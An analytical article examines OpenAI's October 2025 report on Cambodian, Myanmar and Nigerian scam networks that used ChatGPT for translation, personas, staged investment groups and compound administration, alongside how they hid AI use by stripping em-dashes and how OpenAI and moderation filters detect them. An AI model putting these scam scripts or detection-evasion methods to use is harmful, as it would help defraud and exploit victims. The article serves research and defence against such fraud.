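# OpenAI's October 2025 report on scam networks using ChatGPT

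## The report, the scam industry it describes and the evidence behind it

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people the company caught misusing its chatbot, ChatGPT. One chapter covers online scam networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that OpenAI had banned over the previous three months. The networks had used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and web pages, invent personas (false identities, each with a biography and a manner of speaking) and, in one case, handle office administration. Some of the Cambodian networks had told the model to remove em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

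The report came out on 7 October 2025, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) covered it the same day, although the web version of the scam chapter, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), is dated 1 October. Scams are the subject of one of the report's seven case studies and take up fewer than five of about 37 pages. Three of the other case studies cover hacking, two cover covert influence campaigns, and one covers people apparently linked to the Chinese government who wanted help with surveillance. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024. By October 2025, it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, counting all kinds of abuse.

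### Scam compounds

Much of the industry works from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked and held by force, run online fraud in shifts. Survivors interviewed for *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), described walled sites, some larger than 500 acres, with armed guards outside and supermarkets, restaurants and casinos inside. Other operations fit into a hotel, a gated house or a single flat. Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), an investigation based on satellite images, online footage and press reports, lists some 137 suspected sites, most of them in Myanmar. About half show signs of forced labour, trafficking, torture or other abuse. There may be abuse at the others too, since satellite images cannot show whether the people in a building are free to leave.

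At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the scam industry, according to an estimate that OHCHR considers credible. Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Myanmar Witness found that recruiters often did this through false job advertisements on Facebook, TikTok or Telegram. Inside the compounds, managers take away passports, lock the gates and set quotas. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Others worked 16 to 19 hours a day, and some worked through the night to reach victims in distant time zones.

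These details come from a small sample. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors between July and September 2025 and drew on statements from several dozen more. People who have got out may also differ from those still inside. OHCHR's legal position is that anyone a syndicate has deceived or coerced into this work is a victim of trafficking, whatever that person first agreed to. Someone OpenAI calls a scammer or a "threat actor" may therefore be a prisoner, but OpenAI's chapter does not mention this possibility.

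Raids have so far tended to move the industry around. Thirteen days after OpenAI's report, Myanmar's state media announced a raid on KK Park, a notorious compound near the Thai border. In *Myanmar Declares a ‘Zero Tolerance’ Policy for Cyberscams*, Kinetz (2025) reported around 30 compounds along that border and interviewed workers who had fled. One said her company had moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a neighbouring compound to quickly restart a gold-investment fraud against older American men.

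The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in July 2026 that scams cost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). The estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $38 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Scam losses soar in Asia*). Both estimates are rough, as their wide ranges show. The 2025 total excludes losses in the United States and Europe and does not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

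### The romance-baiting scam

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a victim's trust or affection over days to months, then steers them into a fake investment. It is also called "pig butchering", after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) documented one such operation, probably in Cambodia, whose workers used ChatGPT mainly to translate their chats with victims between Chinese and either Japanese or English.

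OpenAI could reconstruct the sequence from those chats. The scammers posed as young women and commented on social media posts by men who were typically over 40 and often in the medical professions. Golf was a common subject, and some of the posts were months or years old. The scammer then sent private messages and within days suggested moving to a more secure app, claiming to distrust social media or to be about to lose access to it. The messages grew affectionate. Then the scammer mentioned how much "she" had made in foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, often on the advice of a relative in finance, and offered to guide the man through the same investment. Once he had paid money into a trading app, the scammer talked up his profits. When he tried to withdraw them, he was told to pay a fee first or met some other obstacle.

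Many attempts failed. Some targets called the approach a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments drew no reaction. Other conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, so OpenAI inferred that at least some victims had paid.

Most cases in the October report are plainer investment frauds. The networks set up fake investment firms and invited people into messaging groups led by a supposed trading expert. They built trust in the expert and the other "investors", and OpenAI mentions no romance.

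### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI names three steps that these scams have in common. In the "ping," scammers make first contact with a stranger. In the "zing," they stir up excitement or fear. In the "sting," they take the victim's money or information.

The names first appeared with a full example in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which has almost the same title as October's. The June report covered a network, probably from Cambodia, that offered people fake paid tasks and used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish, Swahili and German. The ping was a text message offering a job with high pay for almost no work, such as more than $5 for "liking" one TikTok video. (OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces who charged less than $10 for a thousand likes.) In the zing, a "mentor" explained the tasks and talked about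 bonuses, while the recruit saw supposed earnings grow or received a small real payment. In the sting, the scammers demanded a deposit, a handling fee, or a purchase of cryptocurrency to pass on to a "merchant", supposedly to unlock larger rewards. One message asked for only £20, but deposits could reach several hundred dollars.

In June, OpenAI used "zing" to mean creating enthusiasm and "sting" to mean taking money. By October, it had widened the terms to include creating panic and stealing valuable information, so they also cover scams that falsely warn of an imminent loss. The framework is a convenient summary and fits most frauds, including those that predate chatbots.

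One operation may run several kinds of fraud at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described another Cambodian group, which ran investment, romance and gambling schemes and also impersonated the police.

### What OpenAI could see

The October findings draw on three kinds of evidence. The main one is the record of what users of the banned accounts typed and what the model returned. This record can be detailed when scammers use ChatGPT to translate, because they paste in the victim's messages as well as their own replies. Some of the Cambodian users also asked ChatGPT to continue such conversations in the voice of a persona.

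OpenAI came across the second by luck, when one Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers and one of the numbers belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The messages led to WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts, an "expert" and several "investors", appeared to be discussing their trades. OpenAI compared the conversation with its own records and found that the scammers had used ChatGPT to translate all of it from Chinese in a single block. This is the best-supported episode in the chapter, because OpenAI saw the text both being produced and being used on a target. Such comparisons can also show when scammers did not use the model. In June, another investigator received a text from the fake-task network, and the WhatsApp message that followed did not appear to be ChatGPT's work.

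The third kind of evidence is information from other companies, above all Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI wrote in October that each company had shared information that helped further investigation and enforcement, but did not say which findings came from which company. The February report gave more detail. OpenAI had told Meta what it knew about the romance-baiting network, and Meta's investigators concluded that the activity appeared to come from a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. The investigation of a second case in that report, a fake-task scam conducted in Urdu and English, began with a tip from Meta.

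### What OpenAI could not see

OpenAI could see evidence of payments only when someone mentioned them in ChatGPT. It also could not follow most conversations on WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services, beyond what scammers pasted into the model or sent to its investigator. In its February report, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not tell whether the transactions in the chats had taken place, and in its June report that its "limited visibility" made the network's reach hard to measure. Both reports included a passage on the impact of each scam, but the October chapter does not.

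It is also unclear whether the scam networks used other AI models, either through accounts with other companies or by running freely available models on their own computers. OpenAI wrote in October that the groups it banned increasingly seemed to use several models, but its examples were hackers and influence campaigns.

The chapter gives no count of accounts, prompts, victims or losses, or of the networks OpenAI banned, though it describes at least four: two from Cambodia and one each from Myanmar and Nigeria. Its only figures are about people using ChatGPT to spot scams, which OpenAI wrote happens millions of times a month and "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for fraud. OpenAI did not explain how it counted either use. If it missed some of the fraud, the true ratio is presumably lower.

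Readers also have to take the account largely on trust, because the chapter reproduces two screenshots and no prompts from the scammers' accounts. OpenAI was reporting on its own product and has an interest in showing that it catches abuse and that the abuse achieves little. Its willingness to report embarrassing uses makes the account somewhat more credible, but the report covers only cases its investigators caught, and more careful scammers may work differently.

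OpenAI wrote that the networks "likely" originated in the three countries. It was somewhat more confident about the Myanmar operation ("highly likely") and one Nigerian investment scam ("very likely"). It did not give its reasons for these judgements.

OpenAI called the Myanmar operation a "scam center", used the same term for one of the Cambodian networks, and linked some of the networks to organised crime. It did not use the word "compound" in the chapter. Myanmar Witness points out that journalists often treat the two terms as synonyms, and the Myanmar users did ask ChatGPT to help assign dormitory places, which suggests that staff lived on or near the site. OpenAI offered no evidence on whether they could leave. There is even less evidence about the Nigerian network. OHCHR mentions reports of scam centres in West Africa, but OpenAI did not say that this network worked from one, and the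 chapter also covers frauds by people acting alone.

### Uplift and baseline

Researchers who study the misuse of AI use the term "uplift" for how much more a scammer achieves with an AI model such as ChatGPT than with the best tools otherwise available. The baseline is what the scammer would have used without the model, such as ready-made scripts, machine translation or more workers.

Suppose a Chinese-speaking worker can keep up ten conversations in Japanese using ChatGPT, and eight using an ordinary translation program. The uplift from ChatGPT is two conversations. But the worker's ChatGPT records would show all ten, and someone who saw only those records could easily credit the model with all of them.

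The choice of baseline can change the answer considerably. A compound that needs another language can also try to recruit people who speak it. Koroleva reports that advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and several other European languages. Where managers can hold workers by force and withhold much of their pay, extra workers may cost them less than they would cost a lawful business, which would make labour-saving software less valuable to them.

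In its chapters on hacking, OpenAI compared ChatGPT with public sources and found no evidence that it had given a Russian-speaking malware developer any capability not already available there. It concluded that the scam networks had mostly fitted AI into existing methods to gain scale and efficiency, but it did not compare ChatGPT with a translation program, a script or an extra worker. If workers use the time saved to approach more people, the number of victims may rise even though the fraud itself has not changed. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to measure this, which are how many people each worker dealt with, and how many of them paid, with and without the model.

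## What the networks used ChatGPT for, and what did each job before

OpenAI found that most of the scammers' requests to ChatGPT were for simple tasks such as translation. A few networks used it more ambitiously, to invent people and write in their voices. Staff at one scam centre also gave it office work. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, criminal groups already did most of these jobs with translation software, written scripts and large numbers of workers.

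### Translation and message writing

A worker who does not know the victim's language can use ChatGPT to translate both sides of the chat. The worker pastes in the victim's message, reads the translation, writes an answer in Chinese, has ChatGPT translate it, and copies the result into WhatsApp or Telegram. Workers in the romance-baiting network of February 2025 also used ChatGPT to write some of their public comments on social media. OpenAI judged that they had copied at least some of their profile pictures from real models or influencers.

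In the October cases, networks in Cambodia and Nigeria also used text from ChatGPT on websites and in online advertisements for investment firms that did not exist. They promised large profits without risk and tried to get people to pay into fictitious trading platforms. Occasionally, scammers used ChatGPT only for proofreading. The fake-task network of June 2025 had it check the text of websites that imitated luxury design, fashion and travel brands. According to OpenAI, the network's "mentors" claimed to be recruiting for those brands.

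Translation software did much of this work before. ProPublica's *Human Trafficking’s Newest Abuse* follows Fan, a young Chinese man who went to Cambodia in 2021 for what he thought was a marketing job with a food delivery company. His new bosses put him to work defrauding Germans on WhatsApp. Fan knew no German, but all his chats passed through translation software. He worked in a team of eight, and each member had ten phones to keep several chats going. If a target wanted to hear the woman Fan was pretending to be, a colleague who spoke fluent English could record a voice message.

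Criminal groups also bought people who spoke the languages they needed. One advertisement that ProPublica found on Telegram offered six Bangladeshis in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, who "can type and speak English". Another seller wanted $10,000 for a 22-year-old Chinese man but admitted that the man typed very slowly.

Workers who spoke only Chinese could therefore reach foreign victims before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT mostly improved the quality of the translations. An ordinary translation program translates the sentence it receives, while a user can also tell ChatGPT who is supposed to be speaking, to whom and in what mood. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a compound worker who spoke no English and found ChatGPT "much better than google translate", partly because it could adopt different emotional tones. The worker did not say whether more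 victims paid.

OpenAI wrote that one Cambodian network had tried to use AI to make its work "more efficient and error-free". Clumsy wording is a familiar warning sign of fraud, so fewer errors might help a scam even if victims could already understand the messages. ChatGPT is less likely to have helped by adding languages, because translation programs covered dozens of them long before it existed. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) documented scammers also using specialised software built on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to work across languages.

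### Personas

One Cambodian network used ChatGPT to write original material as well as to translate. Its members had the model write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts and trading firm employees, then social media posts as these characters. They also often had ChatGPT answer messages that seemed to come from targets. Workers who do this no longer have to think of replies themselves, though they still decide whether to send them.

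Before chatbots, workers got their personas and many of their replies from managers' manuals. *A scammer's guide* (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025) describes two manuals that the Philippine authorities recovered from compounds near Manila in 2024. One is a nine-page plan, in Chinese, for defrauding women in China within seven days through a fake oil investment.

The persona in this manual is a man born under Taurus, supposedly the most compatible star sign. He has been divorced for six years, has a daughter who lives with his ex-wife, and is working abroad as a manager for the Chinese state oil company Sinopec. His hometown matches the worker's accent. Other details vary with the target. He is a year or two older than she is, and his mother lives near her, but not so near that the two women might know the same people. The worker also memorises that he has a three-bedroom home and an expensive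 car.

The manual gives the first day's greeting word for word. The worker should mention investments by the second day, try to start a romance on the fifth, and introduce the trading platform by the seventh. The manual also sorts women by personality and upbringing, with an approach for each, and contains answers to awkward questions. For instance, if the victim asks why she cannot withdraw her money, the worker warns that frequent withdrawals might attract customer service's attention.

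McPherson and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had used either manual, but two former compound workers told them they had followed seven-day scripts. The manuals turned up after ChatGPT's release, so they do not prove how scammers worked before it. However, ProPublica had already obtained more than 200 training documents on how to deceive strangers and found online shops selling pictures for personas. One shop charged the equivalent of $12 for a set of photos of a muscular man, and another sold hundreds of pictures for less than the price of a cup of coffee.

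A manual can supply a life story, a timetable and stock replies for thousands of victims, but it is much less useful when a target asks something its writer did not foresee. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held in the KK Park compound, had to pass as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer when he wrote to American estate agents. When they quizzed him about cryptocurrency or housing markets in particular American towns, he pasted their questions into ChatGPT and sent back credible answers, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’ at Asia Fraud Compound* (2025). His bosses still provided a day-by-day script for the week, so in his case ChatGPT only filled gaps in the script. Reuters could not verify every detail of his account, but its outline matched the accounts of about a dozen other forced workers.

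Scammers can also choose a persona that few people will question closely. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask much about it. If a chatbot can answer questions about cattle or soybeans, managers have less need to choose personas this way and can match them more closely to the target. This is an inference from two workers' experiences, and OpenAI did not report how the Cambodian network chose its personas.

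A model given the biography and the earlier messages could also keep the style consistent when one worker takes over from another. Fan typically handed the phone to his boss when a victim began to deposit large sums, and several victims told ProPublica that they had sensed more than one person behind the same name. But if a worker left out part of the history, the model might generate a detail that contradicted an earlier one.

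### The staged WhatsApp group

An OpenAI investigator happened across a WhatsApp group that combined translation with many personas. The Cambodian network behind it used ChatGPT to write bulk text messages inviting people to WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's.

Some of the "investors" in the group sounded experienced and confident, others less so. A nervous beginner can raise the doubts a newcomer might have, for the others to answer. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer try investing too. OpenAI described the scheme only up to this suggestion and did not mention any payment.

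Because ChatGPT translated the whole conversation in one block, someone had to split the translation by speaker and post each message from the right account in the right order. OpenAI did not describe that step, but one worker with ten phones, like Fan, could probably have done it alone.

The "investors'" lines in this conversation were written before the newcomer saw any of them, so the "investors" were not chatbots reacting to the newcomer. A worker would have had to answer any question the newcomer asked, with or without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI did not say whether a person or a model wrote the Chinese original.

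Chinese-speaking fraudsters were already running similar groups in 2021. *飆股簡訊瘋傳 當心三陷阱* (邱, 2021), a Taiwanese news report on fraudulent stock tips, describes a man who followed a link in a text message to a group on the messaging app LINE, where a "teacher" analysed the stock market and recommended shares. He bought some and lost more than NT$100,000 (about $3,600). When he complained in the group, the organisers immediately removed him. Other victims also dealt with an "assistant", who sent them lists of shares or offered courses. Taiwan's financial regulator received 96 complaints about illegal investment schemes of this kind in the first half of 2021, and the total had reached 203 by 17 September.

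Such schemes also used scripts. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, reported in about 2019 that Shanghai police had seized seven boxes of script books from one stock-tip ring.

American regulators describe similar roles. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in *Be Alert to Signs of Imposter Investment Scams* that group members who share screenshots of their profits may be accomplices. The SEC, the US securities regulator, charged three supposed trading platforms and four investment "clubs" that allegedly defrauded people through WhatsApp groups. Each club had a "professor" who commented on the markets and an "assistant" who dealt with members.

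ChatGPT may have made it easier to use the trick on Americans. Given the whole conversation, it can track who is answering whom and make a hesitant beginner sound different from an expert. An ordinary translation program can also translate a page of dialogue, but is more likely to make everyone sound alike. The improvement is a matter of degree, and it is unclear whether it brought in more money. The investigator recognised the approach as a scam, but an ordinary recipient might have reacted differently. WhatsApp later banned the groups.

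### Running the Myanmar centre

At the scam centre in Myanmar, staff used ChatGPT to write material for victims and to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage financial accounts. OpenAI did not describe the prompts, so "managing" the accounts could mean anything from setting up a spreadsheet to having the model do the sums. The administrative output presumably went to managers and workers, so it could affect victims only indirectly, by helping the centre run more smoothly.

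Scam compounds produce a lot of ordinary paperwork. The New York Times' *At this office park, scamming the world was the business* describes a finance office at Shunda Park, a Myanmar compound that rebels captured in November 2025. One company there had kept wage receipts, sick-leave forms and medical test results, all in Chinese. Contracts in the office bound workers to Myanmar labour law. One Chinese worker complained that his employers had promised him 30,000 yuan a month (about $4,250) but paid him 30,000 Thai baht (about $940). The office's records showed base salaries of 30,000 baht.

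Shunda Park opened in 2024, so its clerks may have used chatbots too. Fan's experience in 2021 is better evidence of how managers worked without chatbots. At one compound he worked from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. and from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., and slept in a dormitory. His captors also kept track of the price of his release, which rose from $7,000 to $11,700 and then $15,500 as one group sold him to the next.

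ChatGPT probably saved some clerical time on tasks like these, but it may have been more useful for translating between staff. Shunda Park had more than 3,500 workers from nearly 30 countries, according to The New York Times, and many of them would not have been able to read an announcement in Chinese. OpenAI did not report this kind of translation in the Myanmar case, but it did in a later one.

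### The Poipet case

That later case, from July 2026, involved a group that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. OpenAI found that members of the group used ChatGPT to translate staff messages and discussions of work permits, visa overstays and recruitment rewards. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts, loan repayments, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Others used it to create social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits.

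The networks didn't need a chatbot for any of this. Fan accepted a false job offer and fell into debt to his captors in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. But the records from Poipet show that the network used ChatGPT to help manage people who may have been unable to leave, which makes the case more serious than a list of office tasks might suggest.

Some conversations referred to apparent detention, escape attempts and the possible criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to run scams. OpenAI treated these as signs of trafficking, though it could not determine any individual's circumstances. It also acknowledged that people who conduct scams can themselves be victims, which it had not done in October.

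Some users in Myanmar asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams. A manager weighing the risk of arrest might ask that, but the Poipet conversations suggest that a captive worker who feared prosecution after escaping might ask it too. OpenAI did not publish the questions, and their wording might have shown which kind of user was asking.

The Poipet group also generated images to show victims, including forged passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases, and screens from fake gambling and cryptocurrency platforms. When members posing as police demanded a fine, a forged legal notice could make the demand look official.

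Scammers could already buy some of these props or make them with image-editing software. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A worker with no design skills can use a model to make a picture of a trading screen for a particular victim, though a picture does less than a working website.

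OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the Poipet group may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

### Advertising advice for a Nigerian scam

The operators of one Nigerian investment scam used ChatGPT for advice. They asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertisements, how to hide their location, and how to avoid the platforms' restrictions. They also asked it to check a proposed advertisement against one platform's public terms of service. OpenAI did not say how ChatGPT answered or whether the advertisements ever ran.

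Asking ChatGPT to check an advertisement against a platform's rules is a typical grey-zone request, harmless or abusive depending on who asks and why. An honest business might word it the same way. The question about avoiding restrictions is more suspicious, especially alongside the one about hiding a location.

Without a chatbot, the operators could have read the rules themselves, hired someone who knew the advertising business, or submitted an ad to see whether the platform accepted it. OpenAI did not describe how they had worked before, so this baseline is an assumption. The model most likely helped by saving them time with long legal documents and an unfamiliar foreign market. Its compliance advice may have been of limited use, because a platform's public terms cover what it forbids but rarely how it detects violations.

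In the table below, a gain is "reported" if OpenAI or a former worker described it, and "inferred" if it rests only on a comparison of the old and new methods. None of the gains comes with a measurement of how much more money the scammers made.

| Use | Baseline | Likely gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and messages | Translation software, bilingual staff | Fluency and control of tone | Reported: a worker told Gressel and colleagues |
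| Translation and messages | Translation software, bilingual staff | Speed | Reported: OpenAI described AI as an efficiency tool, without figures |
| Personas and replies | Manuals, scripts, purchased photographs | Quick answers to unscripted questions | Reported: Okindo told Reuters |
| Personas and replies | Manuals, scripts, purchased photographs | Consistency when one worker replaces another | Inferred |
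| Staged WhatsApp group | Script books, human accomplices | Distinct, fluent voices in another language | Inferred |
| Administration | Clerks, forms and ledgers | Speed, and communication among staff without a shared language | Inferred |
| Forged documents and job advertisements | Image editing, purchased website copies | Speed, with less need for design skills | Inferred |
| Advertising advice | Reading the rules, hired help, trial and error (assumed) | Speed | Inferred |

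## How scammers hid their use of AI, and how OpenAI found them

### Removing the em-dashes

In the scam chapter, OpenAI wrote that operations probably based in Cambodia had told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its output. In the executive summary, OpenAI mentioned only one network, which had either asked the model to do this or "appears to have removed the em-dashes manually before publication". It is therefore unclear how many networks removed the dashes, and how. OpenAI published no prompt or before-and-after text that would settle this.

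Scammers may have had good reason to remove em-dashes by hand. ChatGPT used to keep writing them even when a user's custom instructions (standing preferences for every chat) said to avoid them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a fix in November 2025, a month after the report, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested models by asking them for essays without em-dashes. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, still used 3.9 per 1,000 words, down from 11.5 without that instruction. The newer GPT-5.4 used none. Asking a model to remove the dashes from a finished text may work better than forbidding them in new writing, and OpenAI did not say which the scammers tried.

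One covert influence campaign, apparently from China, left the em dashes in its posts on X. OpenAI nicknamed the campaign "Nine—emdash Line", a pun on the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea.

### Why readers look for em-dashes

Most keyboards have no key for the em-dash, so people often leave it out of casual writing, while a model can produce it as easily as a comma. One of the earliest known posts linking the dash with ChatGPT appeared on Reddit in October 2024. By early 2025, many internet users treated heavy use of it as a sign of AI, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Em Dash*. OpenAI inferred that the scammers knew about this discussion. That seems right, since there are few other reasons to single out one punctuation mark.

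Researchers disagree on why models use the dash so much. Freeburg suggests that they learn this from web pages written in Markdown, a simple formatting code in which dashes mark lists and divisions. Human raters who prefer tidy prose may reinforce it during later training. Another theory is that the models learned it from digitised nineteenth-century books.

Em-dashes are a poor guide to whether a person or an AI wrote a particular text. In Freeburg's main test, GPT-4.1 used about 10.6 em-dashes per 1,000 words without special instructions, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by human writers ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words, and the highest of those rates was well above that of any of the twelve models.

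Em-dashes are more informative about large collections of text than about individual documents. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined 69,632 medical papers posted online before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.23% had at least one em-dash in their discussion section. Afterwards 11.58% did, and in 2025 the figure was 20.3%. The rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Czuma warns that it cannot show which papers involved AI. A model may also have written parts of the roughly 80% of 2025 papers that had no em-dash in that section.

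A dash may stand out more in a chat than in a medical paper. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. Their answers often conflicted, with some students naming grammatical errors and others naming the absence of errors. The em dash was one of the few signs they largely agreed on. One student found the dashes "kinda out of place" in an informal conversation. A scammer posing as a lonely stranger on WhatsApp might want to remove them for that reason alone.

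### Whether it fooled more victims

OpenAI gave no evidence that removing the dashes brought in more victims or money. Research suggests that any gain was small, because people are bad at spotting AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated material. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions, which are similar to the personas scammers write. They identified the AI-written ones with 50–52% accuracy.

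In one study from Ramos's review, participants who knew that their chat partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. The study had only 21 participants, all women. Most scam targets are presumably like the unwarned group, since they believe they are talking to an investor or a possible partner. If they are not looking for AI, an em-dash is unlikely to alert them.

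Even readers who look for signs of AI may guess wrong. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell a machine translation from a human one. Ten of them relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as the em-dash being "a classic sign", and only five of those ten guessed correctly.

Trying more generally to sound human seems to help a little. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared texts by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by those who had not. Judges who saw one of each picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

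Readers who often write with AI can be much harder to fool. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such readers to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority was wrong about only one, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise them. Deleting one punctuation mark would probably not deceive these readers, although a short text message gives them much less evidence than an article.

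For a potential victim, the signs of fraud matter more than the signs of AI, because honest people also use ChatGPT to translate messages and scammers can write without it. Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that AI can correct a scammer's grammar but that the scam still follows the familiar pattern of ping, zing and sting.

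### Finding scammers among ordinary users

Removing dashes from ChatGPT's text doesn't hide the use of AI from OpenAI, which has a record of the prompts. OpenAI's difficulty is distinguishing scammers from other users, because most of the scammers' requests fell into a grey zone where the same request could have an innocent or harmful purpose. For example, a scammer and someone writing to a friend might both ask ChatGPT to translate "How was your day?" into Japanese.

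Suppose 100 of every 100,000 people who use ChatGPT for translation are scammers, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. It would flag 99 scammers and 999 honest users, so banning everyone flagged would ban about ten honest users for each scammer.

OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. It did not list the patterns it uses against scammers, perhaps because a list would help them avoid detection. The hacking chapters of the October report show some of the ways accounts can be linked. In one case, many Korean-language accounts were active in the same narrow periods, each working on a separate technical task. In another, a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. OpenAI might similarly link accounts in a scam compound if they were active during the same shifts or used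 the same life story with different people.

Scammers are sometimes less careful. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Cambodian network that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its members had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

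Location is a weaker clue because users can disguise it with VPNs. Of the 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, 30 mentioned using VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

Other companies can supply information that OpenAI lacks. WhatsApp cannot normally read its users' encrypted messages, but it can see which accounts create groups and which ones people report. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the investigation of the Poipet group began with a lead from WhatsApp. BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* describes an operation the two companies carried out together before the October report, against a Cambodian group that paid people to "like" social media posts promoting a fake scooter-rental pyramid scheme.

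### A text message, a ban and an excuse

The Cambodian network behind the staged WhatsApp group had texted an OpenAI investigator by chance, which let OpenAI watch the scam from both sides. OpenAI did not say whether it already knew about the network when the text arrived.

WhatsApp then banned the network's groups. OpenAI did not say what prompted the ban. This was a problem for the scammers because the people they had been persuading could now see that WhatsApp had shut down the supposed investment firm's groups, and anyone who had already paid might have started asking for their money back.

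The operators responded to the ban by generating messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting the groups. The investigator received one of these on WhatsApp too, so the scammers could still reach at least some of the groups' members. A ban is one of the clearest warnings a victim can get, but the scammers presented it as proof that their firm was successful enough to have jealous rivals. OpenAI did not report whether anyone believed this explanation.

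OpenAI described this kind of persistence as typical of large scam centres, which often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their methods. It suggested that the scammers might have started removing em-dashes as one of these changes, or in response to online discussion of AI writing. The timing might help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI did not say whether the scammers started before or after it had banned any of their accounts.

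### What moderation filters missed

Investigators cannot read every conversation, so an automatic scam filter would be useful. In December 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools offered to software developers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's Perspective.

The researchers did not want to send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included tactics from a scammers' playbook, such as flattery, invented hardships and hints of wealth. The dialogues covered first contact and the building of trust, but stopped before the demand for money. Three human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers then ran every turn through each tool and counted a dialogue as flagged if the tool flagged at least one turn.

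The table shows the percentage of dialogues that each tool flagged. The researchers also tested 250 dialogues of each of three other kinds.

| Dialogues | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 18.8% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Tax scams | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 0.0% | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, but Gressel and colleagues judged all of its flags, and all those from the other two tools, to be false alarms. The dialogues were scams, but the tools had flagged harmless text in them. For example, OpenAI's tool classified a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Each dialogue had at least 210 turns, so even a tool that rarely made mistakes had many chances to make one.

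Llama Guard's results are the most informative. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which used threats and urgent demands, so it could recognise some frauds from their wording. It failed on romance-baiting because a scammer building trust sounds much like a considerate friend. The other two tools mainly look for abusive or harmful language. They also missed every tax and e-commerce scam, so their failure on romance-baiting is weak evidence of how hard that scam is to detect.

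Real scammers may also write differently from GPT-4.1, and a filter might do better once the conversation turned to money. More importantly, the test did not cover OpenAI's own investigations, which can use account details, links between users and tips from other companies. Gressel and colleagues recommend tools that follow a whole conversation and look for sequences such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. That approach is closer to how OpenAI describes its own work.

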